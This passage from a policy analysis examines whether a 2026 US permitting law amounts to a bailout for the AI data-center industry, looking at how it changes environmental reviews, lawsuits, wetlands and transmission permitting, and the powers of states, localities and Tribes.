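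So the charge holds under the widest definition, because the Act reduces some of the AI industry's costs and risks. But it does the same for wind farms, gas pipelines, mines and public transit, so by this definition Congress bailed them out too. Block noted that bailouts tend to benefit a narrower group than ordinary subsidies do, and the Act benefits a very broad group.

"Giveaway" would be a more accurate word for critics to use than "bailout". A bailout implies that a company is failing and that taxpayers are covering its losses, while a giveaway can go to a rich company. Chow (2026) reported in *Congress's Permitting Bill Is a 'Massive Giveaway' to the AI Data Center* that opponents were calling the bill a "massive giveaway". People can reasonably dispute whether it was massive, or whether the public got enough in return.

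Supporters of the industry would reject both "backdoor" and "bailout." The Center for Data Innovation's *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI* (2026), published three days after the institute's statement, urged pragmatic members of both parties to strengthen American leadership in AI and speed up its adoption. Anyone with those goals has a reason to pass a permitting law that speeds up construction, whether or not the companies are in financial trouble.

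### Does the industry need rescuing?

This is the question that decides whether the Act is a bailout by the institute's own definition. Some AI companies were clearly under strain by the autumn of 2026. In an October article for The Atlantic, which she reprinted with the November commentary, Raskin listed the warning signs:

- In September the software company Oracle invoked "force majeure", a contract term for events outside a company's control, to delay paying debt on a data center. Its share price fell.
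- In October OpenAI significantly cut its forecasts of its own revenue.
- Shares in CoreWeave, a data center company with heavy debts, plunged the same month.
- Investors rushed to buy credit-default swaps, which pay out if a borrower defaults.

Share prices were also high enough to fall a long way. In *After the AI Bubble Crashes*, Baker (2026) valued AI-related companies at well over $25 trillion, in a stock market worth about $80 trillion. China's index of AI companies had already dropped 40 percent. Baker noted that the technology-heavy Nasdaq lost almost 80 percent of its value after the internet boom of the 1990s.

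A crash on that scale would hurt the whole economy. But a company whose shares lose half their value can still pay its debts if it earns enough, and many of the largest builders of data centers earn a lot. Yau and colleagues quoted a J.P. Morgan strategist who attributed 65 to 75 percent of the earnings, profits and capital spending of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, since late 2022 to 42 AI-related companies. They used the figure to show how much AI dominated the stock market, but it is also evidence that much of the industry could pay for a good deal of construction itself.

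In June, Yau and colleagues, who oppose the boom, wrote that the big technology companies seemed to have endless ways to finance their plans, and that electricity was becoming the main obstacle to building more data centers. The troubles on Raskin's list came later, so lenders may have been more cautious by November.

The evidence suggests that the AI industry's biggest companies have large profits, while some of the businesses that borrow to build data centers are financially fragile. The Act does not distinguish between them.

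The Act would also be slow as a bailout, because agencies have to apply the new rules and power lines take years to build even with a permit. A developer that will miss a debt payment next spring gets little from a shorter wildlife review. The best defense of the critics' argument is probably that lenders might be more patient if they expected the project to get power sooner. Yet Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer reported that investors were fleeing AI stocks in November, as the bill was moving through the Senate.

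The argument's claims about the shortage of revenue and the cost of delay are also in tension. If demand for AI is too low to pay for the data centers, building them faster brings the losses forward. If the main obstacle is a shortage of power, as the sponsors believed, the industry has customers and isn't failing. A bailout through permits makes the most sense for a project that has customers but is running out of money while it waits. Such projects may well exist, but the critics' evidence is mostly about the shortage of revenue.

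Little in the bill's history suggests that Congress meant it as a rescue. Senators had been working on similar bills since 2024, long before the troubles on Raskin's list. The hurry in November is easier to connect with the AI industry, but the end of the congressional session also explains it. The Act supports the industry, but the bailout charge remains unproven by the institute's own definition, because critics haven't shown that the industry was near collapse or that Congress passed the Act to save it.

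### Where an ordinary bailout could come from

A later rescue with public money is a more serious possibility. The economist Gerald Epstein warned that the AI bubble could burst in an interview with Polychroniou (2026), *Taxpayers Must Not Be on the Hook for Bailing Out the AI*. Scherer's earlier report for the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, treated a bailout as still to come. *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires* urged policymakers to prepare to refuse one if the market collapsed.

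Raskin thinks the president could arrange the financial phase of the bailout without Congress. Since 1932 the Federal Reserve has had the power to lend to companies in "unusual and exigent circumstances", though it didn't use that power for some seventy years, until the 2008 crisis. Congress later barred the Federal Reserve from using it to save a single company, but Raskin argues that officials have claimed more authority in each emergency since, and that Trump would use the power to reward allies. If Raskin is right, this phase of the bailout doesn't depend on BAAJA.

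Another possible route to a bailout is life insurance. Dayen (2026), in *The AI Bailout Could Be Baked Into the AI Bubble*, pointed out that private credit companies, which lend outside the banking system, own many AI-related assets. Their parent firms often own life insurers, and Dayen argued that those insurers end up holding the bad loans. If enough data center loans failed, an insurer could fail too. The lender would have passed its losses to others, and state guaranty funds would pay the insurer's policyholders. Casey and Posner would probably not call that a bailout, because the policyholders would be claiming under an existing scheme, as bank depositors do, but Block's definition was broad enough to include such schemes.

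The Act creates neither of these routes, but it could change how much money is at stake. If companies borrow and build more because of it and demand then falls short, more debt will go unpaid and the government will face more pressure to step in. If demand holds up, earlier connections will help the borrowers repay. The institute wants Congress to declare in advance that it won't rescue AI companies that fail. Congress tried something similar after 2008, when it listed ending bailouts among the purposes of the Dodd-Frank Act. Casey and Posner doubt that such promises can last, because a future Congress facing a crisis can set them aside.

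## How does the Act speed up data centers and their power supply?

The Act does little to speed up data centers themselves, because most need few or no federal permits. It does more for the pipelines, power lines and power plants that serve them. A very large AI site tends to need several of these, so the Act helps it more than an ordinary data center. The institute's word "supercharges" may fit some of these large projects, but it is still uncertain how much faster the industry as a whole will build.

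The headline of Blum's article in Fortune used the same word as the institute, describing legislation to "super charge" data center growth, though it also listed renewable energy and fossil fuels. Heatmap News reported that Jared Huffman, the senior Democrat on the House Natural Resources Committee, claimed the bill was really "about" data centers and the energy projects that power them.

The sponsors made the most important changes to the text in the substitute they released on 7 November, six days before the institute's statement. Some of the edits went further than the "clarifying, conforming, and technical" changes described in the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee's *Lee, Capito, Heinrich, and Whitehouse Release Substitute Amendment*. The Senate passed the substitute, and the House agreed to it on 1 December, according to *HR 2347* (2025), a page on the legislation-tracking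 website LegiList. So the institute was responding to a text that already contained these edits, while some of the best-known criticism of the bill describes the September version.

### Which data centers need a federal permit

Under the Federal Power Act, states decide where most power plants can be built, including plants at data centers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Center Energy Infrastructure* (2025). Gas turbines and backup generators may need permits under the federal Clean Air Act, but state or local agencies issue most of those permits. In November 2025, Virginia had more than 660 data centers, and its environmental agency listed 184 air construction permits for them, mostly for backup diesel engines.

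A data center project usually needs federal permission for one of these reasons:

- It fills a wetland or stream that the Clean Water Act protects, which takes a permit from the Army Corps of Engineers.
- It needs a new interstate gas pipeline, which takes a certificate from FERC. A pipeline that stays within one state generally needs only the state's approval.
- It uses federal land. In July 2025 the Department of Energy picked four sites where it wanted private companies to build AI data centers and power plants.
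- It relies on a new or restarted nuclear plant, which takes a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, or on a new private hydropower dam, which takes one from FERC.

Data center projects differ in how much federal permission they need. The developers of the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, planned 360 megawatts of on-site gas turbines, which may need little federal permission. At Homer City in Pennsylvania, the developer planned 4,500 megawatts of on-site gas power. That plant needs a new link to the interstate pipeline network, and therefore a FERC certificate.

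The Congressional Research Service suggested that energy projects for larger data centers were more likely to need federal approval. AI companies build the largest data centers, so a law about federal permits matters more for their projects than for most of the roughly 4,200 data centers already operating in the United States.

### Fewer and faster environmental studies

NEPA applies only to a "major federal action". In 2023, Congress narrowed that term to exclude projects with little federal money or control, and Section 1102 of the Act adds more exclusions. The ENR and EPW Democrats listed several that the sponsors edited in November. One covers projects that the Department of Transportation helps fund, if the federal share is below $10 million. Another covers federally funded broadband along a route that an agency has already studied. A third covers the repair or replacement of wired communications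 networks, with no limit on how much capacity the owner adds.

None of these is specifically about data centers. Faster work on fiber-optic cable may help a remote data center a little, but not if the company can't get electricity for it.

Section 1105 probably matters more, because it changes how an agency decides what kind of study to do. In its summary of the September bill, the Congressional Research Service described four changes:

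- An agency can combine two or more categorical exclusions. If one exclusion covers a short access road and another covers a small substation, a project with both could now skip the detailed study. The agency can't stack overlapping exclusions that depend on acreage, size or cost, so two five-acre exclusions don't add up to a ten-acre one.
- An agency can skip its own study if a state, a Tribe or another federal agency has done an equivalent review.
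- Once the lead agency decides how much study a project needs, the other agencies have to accept that decision.
- A developer can ask for a full environmental impact statement where a shorter assessment would do, perhaps because it expects the longer document to hold up better in court.

Bookbinder (2026) objected to the use of state and Tribal reviews because he saw no requirement that they be adequate. The Congressional Research Service's wording suggests there is at least a test, since a review must be "functionally equivalent" to one under NEPA. Agencies and courts will decide how demanding that test is.

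The Act also tightens deadlines. Since 2023, agencies have had two years to finish an impact statement and one year to finish an assessment, with extensions allowed. Bookbinder wrote that the bill put every step before the study and the permit on a strict schedule that the applicant could enforce in court. If a review is late, the senior career managers responsible have to spend at least half their workweek fixing the problem, and the head of the agency can't travel more than 25 miles from the office on official business until the agency finishes the review. Bookbinder called these rules "somewhat bizarre" and wondered if they were constitutional. The November substitute made clear that the travel limit could apply to the head of the Army Corps, the agency a data center developer is most likely to need a permit from.

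None of these changes takes full effect immediately. Section 1103 gives each agency 180 days, until about 1 June 2027, to rewrite its NEPA procedures.

Bookbinder pointed out that a shorter NEPA study gives environmental groups less time to organize and inform the public. The lost time could matter a good deal in a fight over a data center, where residents may first hear about the project when someone applies for a permit. But groups would lose this time only on projects where NEPA already applied.

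### Tighter limits on lawsuits

Section 1110 replaces the general rules on suing agencies with special ones for NEPA. Opponents have 150 days to challenge a study, down from six years, and must file in a federal court of appeals instead of a district court. Only people who commented on the project can sue, only over an issue they raised themselves, and only if they face "direct harm", which Bookbinder said the bill left undefined.

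Bookbinder didn't think the shorter deadline mattered much, though he has every reason to attack it. Groups that follow a project closely usually sue as soon as they can anyway. He was more worried about what happens after they win. A court that finds a study inadequate can no longer cancel the permit for that reason. It can only send the study back, and the permit stays in force while the agency corrects it. A judge also can't temporarily halt construction over a NEPA violation alone.

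This makes it much less risky for a developer to start work while a lawsuit is pending. The building may be finished by the time the agency has redone its study. Bookbinder expected that agencies would therefore put "absolutely minimal effort" into their studies.

He also conceded in a footnote that the change was smaller than it looked. Judges had already become reluctant to cancel permits over weak studies because the agency usually reached the same decision again, and the Supreme Court's 2025 ruling on the Utah railway had made them even more reluctant.

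C2ES Action (2026), the advocacy partner of the Center for Climate and Energy Solutions, hired the law firm Arnold & Porter to examine objections that 17 state attorneys general had sent to Senate leaders on 9 November. The firm's lawyers concluded that the bill left remedies under other environmental laws unchanged, with some exceptions. If the Corps grants a wetlands permit that breaks the Clean Water Act itself, a judge can still cancel it. The lawyers also expected NEPA studies to keep some value, because agencies rely on them to defend their permits. C2ES Action supported the bill, but the firm's analysis is compatible with Bookbinder's on this point. A data center with a poor NEPA study is now fairly safe only if it has no other legal weakness.

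The substitute softened the rules slightly. The requirement to have commented doesn't apply to projects whose comment periods ended before the Act became law. Lawsuits about gas pipelines and power lines under FERC's laws go to the federal appeals court in Washington, and most others go to the appeals court for the project's area. The ENR and EPW Democrats' list shows no change to the 150 days or to the rule that keeps permits in force.

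### Filling wetlands

Under section 404 of the Clean Water Act, the Corps gives permission to fill wetlands and streams in two ways. A project with large effects needs an individual permit, with its own public notice and NEPA study. For common activities with small effects, the Corps issues a nationwide permit, which works like a standing approval for anyone who meets the conditions. The Corps does the NEPA study once, when it issues the nationwide permit, not for each project.

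The nationwide permit for commercial buildings normally covers up to half an acre of filling. The Corps approves most pipeline crossings under Nationwide Permit 12 and most power line crossings under Nationwide Permit 57, according to the Congressional Research Service. A 100-mile pipeline might cross dozens of streams, so its developer would face a very different process without Permit 12.

In 2020 a federal court ruled that the Army Corps of Engineers had to consult wildlife agencies about its nationwide permit program, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Army Corps Sued Again For Failing to Protect Waterways, Endangered Wildlife* (2026). The Corps reissued Permit 12 in January 2026. In July the center and other groups sued again, arguing that the Corps hadn't analyzed the danger of oil spills or the loss of tens of thousands of acres of waterways.

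Section 1204 of the Act is meant to end this uncertainty. It gives the Corps a list of nationwide permits to maintain, and the Institute for Progress said the aim was to provide certainty for those permits and limit court review. According to LegiList's summary, the final text limits the time for reviewing permits to fill wetlands. The substitute also clarified when the Environmental Protection Agency can put an area off limits to such permits. Pipeline companies probably gain more from these changes than data center companies do, because a data center can often avoid a wetland by moving a building, while a long pipeline has to cross the rivers along its route.

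The Supreme Court had already eased federal permitting for many data centers before the Act. In 2023 it ruled in *Sackett v. EPA* that the Clean Water Act covers only wetlands with a continuous surface connection to a lasting body of water. Willson (2026), in *The ‘time-consuming’ permits dozens of data centers are skipping*, reported in July that the narrower law was letting new data centers speed through federal permitting. Gerber (2026), in *How 5 Indiana data centers avoided needing federal water permits*, found five cases in Indiana. A change in wetlands policy also sped up a $6 billion project in central Arkansas, according to Cline (2026) in *Inside the federal push for a $6 billion data center*. These projects all benefited before the Act existed, so they are poor evidence of what it will do, but they suggest that many developers had little left to gain from section 1204.

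### Keeping permits once granted

The Project Certainty title covers what happens after a developer has its permits. Before the Act, an agency's power to suspend or change a permit depended on the law under which it had issued the permit. Section 1401 adds a general limit. An agency can't change or revoke a permit if that would delay a project's construction or keep the project from running at "normal capacity", unless one of several exceptions applies.

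Bookbinder, who had warned that this title would freeze a project's permits, also thought it would make it "virtually impossible" for the government to enforce those permits or other environmental laws against the project. He was writing on 30 October, about the September version. The substitute then made several changes that bear directly on his objection:

- It added harm to human health and harm to the environment to the reasons for acting against a project.
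- It made clear that an agency can act under any applicable law or regulation.
- It changed "full" capacity to "normal" capacity.
- It limited the protection to projects that already have all the federal permits they need.
- It required proof of bad faith before a developer can collect additional damages.

Arnold & Porter's lawyers mainly emphasized the exception for action under "any applicable law or regulation". They thought it would let a future government adopt new pollution rules for everyone and apply them to projects that already had permits. They also argued that section 1401 wouldn't block inspections and many fines, because these don't change a permit or stop a project.

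If the exception is that broad, though, the rule gives developers little protection, because an agency that wants to stop a project can nearly always name a law it is acting under, as the Interior Department did when it cited national security against Revolution Wind. Courts usually avoid reading an exception so broadly that it cancels the rule, so they will probably look for a reading in between. Until they do, neither wind nor gas developers can be sure how much protection they have.

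The title also addresses agencies that treat one kind of project worse than others (Section 1402) and unreasonable delay (Section 1403). Under Section 1402, as changed in November, a developer must show that a denial was in bad faith and can use a pattern of such denials as evidence. The comparison covers ten years, up from five in the September bill, and the government can respond by giving a lawful reason for the pattern.

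These rules help data centers less than they help pipelines. A data center built in two years is only briefly exposed to a change of president, and one that needs no federal permits has nothing for section 1401 to protect. Pipelines and long power lines can take much longer to build, so their investors have more reason to fear the next administration. Data centers benefit indirectly, because the rules make those investors more willing to fund the lines that supply them.

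### Gas pipelines

An interstate gas pipeline needs a FERC certificate, a NEPA study and permission to cross rivers and wetlands, so several parts of the Act help it. The new rules on suing over NEPA change less here than elsewhere. Under the Natural Gas Act, opponents already had only 60 days to go to court after FERC ruled on their request to reconsider, and they could argue only issues they had raised themselves. Pipeline companies gain assurance that they won't lose their certificate over a flawed NEPA study, along with steadier nationwide permits and protection under section 1401. The Act also changes the power states have over water crossings through section 401 certification.

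The Act also makes it easier to extract gas. It removes federal permit requirements for some oil and gas drilling on land the federal government doesn't own, according to LegiList.

When Energy Transfer announced its Desert Southwest pipeline through Texas, New Mexico and Arizona in August 2025, it cited data center expansion, population growth and high-tech industry as reasons. That pipeline needs a FERC certificate, but the gas line for Amazon's planned fuel cells in Columbus, Ohio, doesn't because it stays within the state. So even for data centers that run on gas, how much the Act helps depends on where the fuel comes from.

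### New power lines

The transmission title is meant to get more lines built and more use out of existing ones. Before the Act, FERC required utilities to take part in regional planning, where they could look for a shared line that would be cheaper or more useful than separate local ones. There was no equally strong process for planning lines between regions. Sections 2103 to 2106 rewrite the planning rules, and the Institute for Progress put lines between regions first in its account of what these sections would achieve. Section 2105 also prohibits the "right of first refusal", which lets the utility already serving an area claim a new line before any competitor can bid for it. Section 2101 gives FERC more power to approve certain interstate lines itself.

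The quickest gains may come from sections 2102 and 2109, which don't depend on new routes. Section 2102 eases reconductoring, which means replacing the wires on existing towers with ones that can carry more power. Section 2109 promotes equipment that lets operators run existing lines closer to their real limits. A utility can do this work much faster than it can get a new 200-mile route approved.

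Section 2110 speeds up interconnection queues, the waiting lists of power plants that want to join the grid. Before a plant can connect, the grid operator has to study whether it would overload any part of the grid. More plants mean more power for data centers, but the section's heading refers only to generators. Data centers also need a study before they can connect. In December 2025, the Congressional Research Service noted that this process had no national standard and that the local utility often ran it. A data center company could therefore benefit from a faster queue for power plants and still have to wait for its own connection.

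Data centers were already influencing which transmission lines got built. PJM, which runs the grid in much of the eastern United States, supported a 67-mile high-voltage line in Maryland partly because data centers were adding more demand than it had expected. This supports the institute's argument, because some of the "new transmission" will exist mainly to serve data centers, even though the term suggests a general public good. Other customers may use the line too, and the Act's payment rules address the separate question of who pays for it.

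### Two sites under the old and new rules

Suppose a company buys 300 acres of dry farmland and plans a data center with 250 megawatts of its own gas turbines, fueled by a pipeline within the state. Before the Act, the company needed county zoning approval, a state air permit for the turbines, and probably a state permit for rainwater runoff. It needed no federal permit, so NEPA didn't apply and opponents had no federal study to challenge.

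The Act changes almost nothing in this case. Section 1203 lets some water discharge permits last longer, which reduces paperwork later. The county can still reject the project. If the local pipeline is too small and the company needs an interstate one, the Act helps, but only through the pipeline company's permits.

Suppose a second company picks a site beside a river. It wants to fill three acres of protected wetland and needs power from a new line that would cross a state border and some federal land. The Corps grants the wetlands permit on 1 March 2027.

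| Step | Before the Act | Under the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to fill the wetland | Individual permit from the Corps, since three acres is over the nationwide limit | Still an individual permit, with less time for reviewing it |
| Environmental study | Agencies could disagree about how much study the project needed | The lead agency decides for all of them and can accept an equivalent state review |
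| Last day to sue over the Corps's study | 1 March 2033 | 29 July 2027 |
| A court finds the study inadequate | The judge could cancel the permit | The permit stays in force while the agency corrects the study |
| A new president wants to withdraw the permit | Depends on the law behind the permit | The agency needs one of the listed reasons, once the project has all its federal permits |
| Approval of the power line's route | Each state approves its own stretch | FERC can approve the route if the line qualifies |

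The second company gains at nearly every step, but its opening date still depends on the power line. Suppose planning and permits for the line would have taken seven years and construction three. If the Act halved the time for planning and permits, the line would open after six and a half years instead of ten. That would be a remarkable improvement for an American transmission line, but a data center built in two years would still stand idle for four and a half years unless it had another source of power.

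### What developers have said they need

That wait explains why developers buy turbines. Some told the trade press in 2025 that generating their own power was faster than getting it from the grid because they could avoid certain regulatory processes that apply to utility-owned power plants, according to the Congressional Research Service. On-site power appealed to these companies partly because it needed fewer permits, so a law that makes permits easier to get narrows that advantage. This is one reason to doubt that every part of the industry gains equally.

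Other companies wanted to connect to the grid. A partner in a planned data center in Montana said a full energy supply would require renewable power, on-demand power, and equipment to connect to the existing grid. In Pennsylvania, the utility PPL said data centers that together needed more than 13 gigawatts were in advanced stages of planning in its area. If they all opened, it expected to be 6 gigawatts short within five to six years.

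These statements predate the bill, so they show what companies wanted rather than what they think of the result. They do match what the Act offers, as did the coalition letter on faster permits. A utility also has an interest in predicting a shortage, because it earns a profit on what it builds. The Congressional Research Service was less alarmed in December 2025, finding that the industry had gotten enough electricity so far but that power might become the main physical limit on its growth.

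### Would new lines replace on-site gas?

Climate and environmental groups split over the bill, as ABC News' *How bipartisan permitting bill could reshape the energy landscape, including data centers* (2026) reported. Opponents feared it would bring more gas plants. Earthjustice, an environmental litigation group, warned that it would "fast-track the dirty data center buildout".

Supporters replied that the gas plants would be built anyway, because the grid was expanding too slowly. Developers had proposed about 90 gigawatts of gas plants at data center sites, while the country built only about 300 miles of high-voltage line in 2024. Supporters argued that a company that can connect to a grid with plenty of wind and solar power won't bother to run its own turbines, so the way to reduce on-site gas is to build lines faster.

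The first figure, 90 gigawatts, equals roughly 7 percent of the country's generating capacity of about 1,300 gigawatts. But developers drop many proposals, and some may have counted the same demand in more than one place. The second figure is strong evidence that the grid was growing slowly. The line from the Southwest that Senator Heinrich described is 550 miles long, nearly twice what the whole country built that year.

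Together, the two figures also show how hard the supporters' plan would be to carry out. Heinrich's line serves a 3.5-gigawatt wind farm. Replacing 90 gigawatts of gas would take about 26 lines of that size, or some 14,000 miles. Building them would take nearly 50 years at the 2024 rate, and about 12 years at four times that rate. The estimate is crude, since many data centers are closer to a source of power than that, and better wires on existing towers would cover part of the need. But a wind farm produces its full output only some of the time, so more lines would be needed. Even so, new lines seem unlikely to replace most of the proposed gas plants before the 2030s.

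Timing also weakens the supporters' argument, because a company that needs power in 2028 will install turbines whether or not a line is due in 2033. Once it has paid for them, it only has to cover fuel and upkeep, so it may keep running them after the line arrives. The argument is stronger for sites that haven't been planned yet, and for companies willing to switch off their turbines once the line is ready.

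New lines can also carry power from gas plants, which the Act makes easier to permit too. The supporters' case therefore rests on a prediction about which plants companies will build once gas, wind and solar are all easier to approve. Wind and solar farms often benefit more from long lines, because they have to go where the wind and sun are, while a gas plant can be near its customers.

Modelling could test that prediction. C2ES Action and its partner organization commissioned an independent economic model. They said it found that the bill would lower household electricity prices and cut the power sector's carbon dioxide emissions, but C2ES Action did not give the size of either effect in its 28 November letter to the committee leaders.

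The phrase "power sector" may also leave out the plants in dispute. In federal energy statistics, the electric power sector means plants whose main business is selling electricity to the public, which could exclude turbines that a data center company owns and runs for itself. If the model used that definition, power sector emissions could fall while on-site turbines burned more gas, and we would learn little from the result about whether new lines draw data centers away from those turbines.

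## Does the Act take power from states, localities and Tribes?

The Act takes power from states and Tribes, but almost none from the towns and counties that decide where most data centers go. A county can still refuse a data center or pause all new ones. A state can no longer count on blocking an interstate power line, and it will find it harder to protect its waters by stopping a federally permitted project. Tribes have less say when a federal agency reviews a project that could damage places sacred to them.

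The institute's claim that the bill "preempts the few levers" these authorities have is therefore too broad. It applies well to power lines, loosely to water and Tribal consultation, and hardly at all to local control of data centers.

### The levers over a data center

Local governments hold the most direct powers over data centers. They can ban or pause new ones and stop existing ones from expanding, according to *Local Interventions*, part of the AI Now Institute's toolkit. Many of these measures work through zoning, as the institute's *Zoning & Land Use* explains. In *No Buildout For Billionaires* (2026), Local Progress told local officials that companies were counting on quick approvals before communities could assess the risks, and that stricter standards would upset those plans.

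States can add to these powers. In August 2026, Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania signed an order that requires data center developers to get local approval before the state issues permits, the law firm McGuireWoods (2026) reported. Maine's legislature passed a statewide moratorium, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it in April over an exemption issue affecting a $550 million redevelopment in the town of Jay. Mills later signed a law that bars data centers from some state business incentives.

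| Lever | Who holds it | What the Act does | Section |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoning | Cities and counties | Leaves it alone | None |
| Moratoria | Local governments and states | Leaves them alone | None |
| Building permits | Cities and counties | Leaves them alone | None |
| Air permits for turbines and generators | State and local agencies | Leaves them alone | None |
| Tax breaks | States and local governments | Leaves them alone | None |
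| Water discharge permits | Mostly states | Narrows slightly, because some permits last longer before renewal | 1203 |
| Utility regulation | State commissions | Narrows, by giving FERC more say over grid planning and what data centers pay | 2103 to 2107 |
| Approval of interstate power lines | States | Removes the final veto | 2101 |
| Section 401 certification | States and approved Tribes | Narrows | 1202 |
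| Consultation on historic and sacred places | Tribes | Narrows | 2301 |

The Act leaves half of these levers alone, and it weakens the others mostly where a project already needs federal approval.

### Is a local moratorium still lawful?

The Act does not change whether a local moratorium is lawful. Federal law can displace a local rule in three main ways. First, Congress can explicitly say that it does. Second, the local rule can conflict with federal law, either because nobody could obey both or because the local rule obstructs Congress's goals. Third, federal regulation can cover a subject so completely that it leaves no room for local rules.

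The Act does none of these things to data center moratoria. The September bill had 72 sections, and none had zoning, land use or moratoria in its heading. The two titles that the sponsors added in November don't deal with those subjects either. A section can include provisions that its heading doesn't mention, but the bill's critics would probably have found a ban on local moratoria. The state attorneys general, for example, had good reason to object to one, but the objections that C2ES Action's lawyers attributed to them concerned permit certainty, water, NEPA lawsuits, wildlife and historic places.

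There is no direct conflict either. Suppose the Army Corps lets a company fill three acres of wetland for a data center, and the county then pauses all data center construction for a year. The permit doesn't require anyone to build, so the company can obey both governments by waiting. On its standard permit form, the Corps also warns the holder to get any state and local approvals the law requires.

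A developer's best argument would be that a moratorium obstructs Congress's aim of building faster. That argument is weak because the Act speeds up federal reviews but doesn't entitle anyone to build a data center. Courts also tend to assume that Congress leaves land use to states and localities unless it clearly says otherwise.

Federal preemption already posed little threat to moratoria. The July 2025 executive order on data centers did not override state permits, zoning or energy regulation, according to MultiState, a firm that tracks state policy. A separate House bill, Barrett's *Protecting Local Control of Data Centers Act*, would go further by forbidding the preemption of state or local zoning and permitting of data centers on nonfederal land. BAAJA contains no comparable guarantee, so a later Congress could override local rules without first having to repeal such a guarantee.

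The bigger risks to a moratorium come from state law and poor drafting. Local governments get their powers from the state, and a state legislature can take them away. A landowner can also sue, arguing that the pause takes property without compensation. In 2002 the Supreme Court upheld pauses on building around Lake Tahoe that had lasted 32 months. It ruled that a moratorium does not automatically take property, but that particular moratoriums can still be challenged.

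*Moratorium Nation* (2026) analyzed 348 moratorium texts and found that many were badly written. Fewer than one in four contained the findings that courts expect, which state the problem and why it calls for a pause. Fifty-nine percent did not define what they were pausing. A county that pauses "data centers" without defining them is at greater legal risk from its own wording than from BAAJA, because a judge could have to decide whether the ordinance covers a hospital's server room.

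Montgomery County, Maryland, has a more careful moratorium. It covers projects that don't yet have building permits, and council members have described it as a way to gain time, not a permanent ban, according to S&P Global. Councilmember Evan Glass wanted answers about the Potomac River, electricity rates and nearby communities before the county wrote lasting rules. The Act does not stop the county from getting those answers before it writes the rules.

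A moratorium still can't block everything a data center needs. FERC approved interstate gas pipelines over local objections before the Act, and it can now do the same for more power lines. Local zoning also has little force on federal land, a gap that led to a fight in the Senate in November. In *BAAJA backers admit permitting bill will speed data center construction*, Groetzinger (2026) reported for the Center for Western Priorities, a conservation group, that Oregon's senators, Ron Wyden and Jeff Merkley, objected to a schedule for amendment votes during an effort to keep data centers off public land. A local ban may offer little protection to a county next to a federal site, but that was also true before the Act.

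### What the Act gives localities and states

The Act's Data Center Community Assistance Program offers local governments federal technical help in judging data center proposals. The program was not in the September bill's table of contents, so the sponsors appear to have added it in the November substitute, about a week before the institute's statement. *5 Things You Didn't Know About BAAJA and Data Centers*, in the trade publication Data Center Frontier, said provisions in the bill could redefine "the industry's relationship with American communities". The publication's readers were mostly in the data center industry.

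Technical help could matter most in small places. A rural county may have one or two planners, while the developer has engineers, lawyers and its own forecasts of noise, water use and power demand. If the company says its cooling system will use 300,000 gallons of water a day, the county needs someone who can check whether that is an average or a summer peak. A county that understands a proposal can set better conditions, or refuse it for reasons that will hold up in court.

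But the program's advice doesn't give a county the power to refuse anything it couldn't refuse before. The program's value also depends on its funding and on who gives the advice. An administration that wants data centers built quickly may not give very skeptical advice.

Section 2114 may help more places because it provides for collecting data on large computing sites, which would let a county compare a developer's promises with what similar sites use. If the government publishes only regional totals, though, a planning board won't learn much about one company's record.

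States also gain some responsibilities. Under section 1304, a state can take over the federal government's role in wildlife consultations, and state reviews can sometimes replace a NEPA study. These powers can help a state speed up a project but do little to help it stop one.

### Power lines that a state refuses

The clearest case of preemption in the Act is section 2101, on interstate transmission lines.

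FERC's backstop power from 2005 came with conditions that proved hard to meet. The Department of Energy first had to designate the area as a national interest corridor. FERC could then usually act only if a state had withheld approval for more than a year. In 2009 a federal appeals court decided that a state that refused a line outright had not "withheld" approval, so FERC could not override a prompt refusal. Two years later another court threw out the only two corridors. Congress changed the law in 2021 so that FERC could act after a refusal, but the line still had to be in a designated corridor. By 2025 FERC had not approved any lines this way.

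*Senate permitting bill would expand federal role in transmission siting* (DiGangi, 2026) reports that the bill removed the corridors and let FERC issue permits for transmission projects that are in the public interest. A developer can now go to FERC when a state refuses or delays, without waiting for the Department of Energy to designate a corridor.

The Grain Belt Express shows how much that could change. Its developer wanted to carry wind power about 800 miles from Kansas to Indiana. Kansas approved its part of the route, but Missouri's utility commission rejected the line in 2015 and again in 2017, before approving it in 2019. Missouri could hold up the whole project because the line wouldn't work with a gap in it. Under the Act, the developer could have asked FERC to decide after the first refusal.

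States lose a veto here, because their refusal no longer necessarily stops a project. They can still review a line, attach conditions to their own approval and argue against the project at FERC. But their position is weaker even in cases that never reach FERC, because a developer has less reason to accept an expensive detour if it thinks FERC will approve the direct route.

Law360's *Permitting Bill Gives FERC A Bigger Enforcement Hammer* reports that, according to experts, the September bill would also extend FERC's enforcement to an unprecedented degree into grid planning that states had traditionally overseen. This could matter more over time than the siting power, because planners choose which lines a region needs before anyone applies for a permit.

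Mark Christie, a former FERC chairman who had earlier regulated utilities in Virginia, thought that the bill was promising but that some of its provisions overreached. In *The Senate permitting bill holds promise but needs amendments* (Christie, 2026), he argued for targeted changes to limit the damage, a milder position than the institute's.

Representative Josh Harder, a California Democrat who supported the bill, told DiGangi (2026), in *BAAJA gives federal regulators ‘bigger hammer’ to break transmission blocks*, that the rules for sharing costs among states were probably its most important part. He hoped they would lead to more cooperation and less finger-pointing. His hope is plausible. A state often resists a transmission line because its residents would live beside the towers while customers elsewhere got the power. If those customers pay for the line, the state has one less reason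 to refuse, and FERC may rarely need to overrule anyone.

Data centers strengthen the case for letting states refuse transmission lines. A state may reasonably object to giving up farmland for a line that mainly serves data centers in another state. Under the old rules, it could keep refusing. Now FERC can decide that the wider public interest outweighs the objection, and the state has to rely on FERC to give the loss of farmland proper weight.

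Yet many of the bill's opponents were happiest to accept this loss of state power. Earthjustice campaigned against the bill, but its *Guide to the Impacts of the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* (2026) praised the "very positive provisions" for modernizing and expanding the grid. St. John (2026) reported in *Transmission lines are the big winner of new permitting reform bill* that other environmental groups that fought the bill also considered its transmission reforms vital to climate goals. These groups wanted the federal government to have more power over transmission lines, but they wanted states to keep their power over pollution. The institute's statement doesn't make that distinction, although the institute's support for wind and solar power gives it a reason to.

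### Water and Section 401

Section 401 of the Clean Water Act lets a state block a federal permit for a project that may discharge into protected waters. The state has up to a year to approve the project, set conditions, refuse or waive its right to decide. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Regulatory Tracker* noted that states had used this power to stop coal terminals, pipelines and liquefied natural gas export plants. Tribes have the same power if the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has approved them to act like a state for this purpose.

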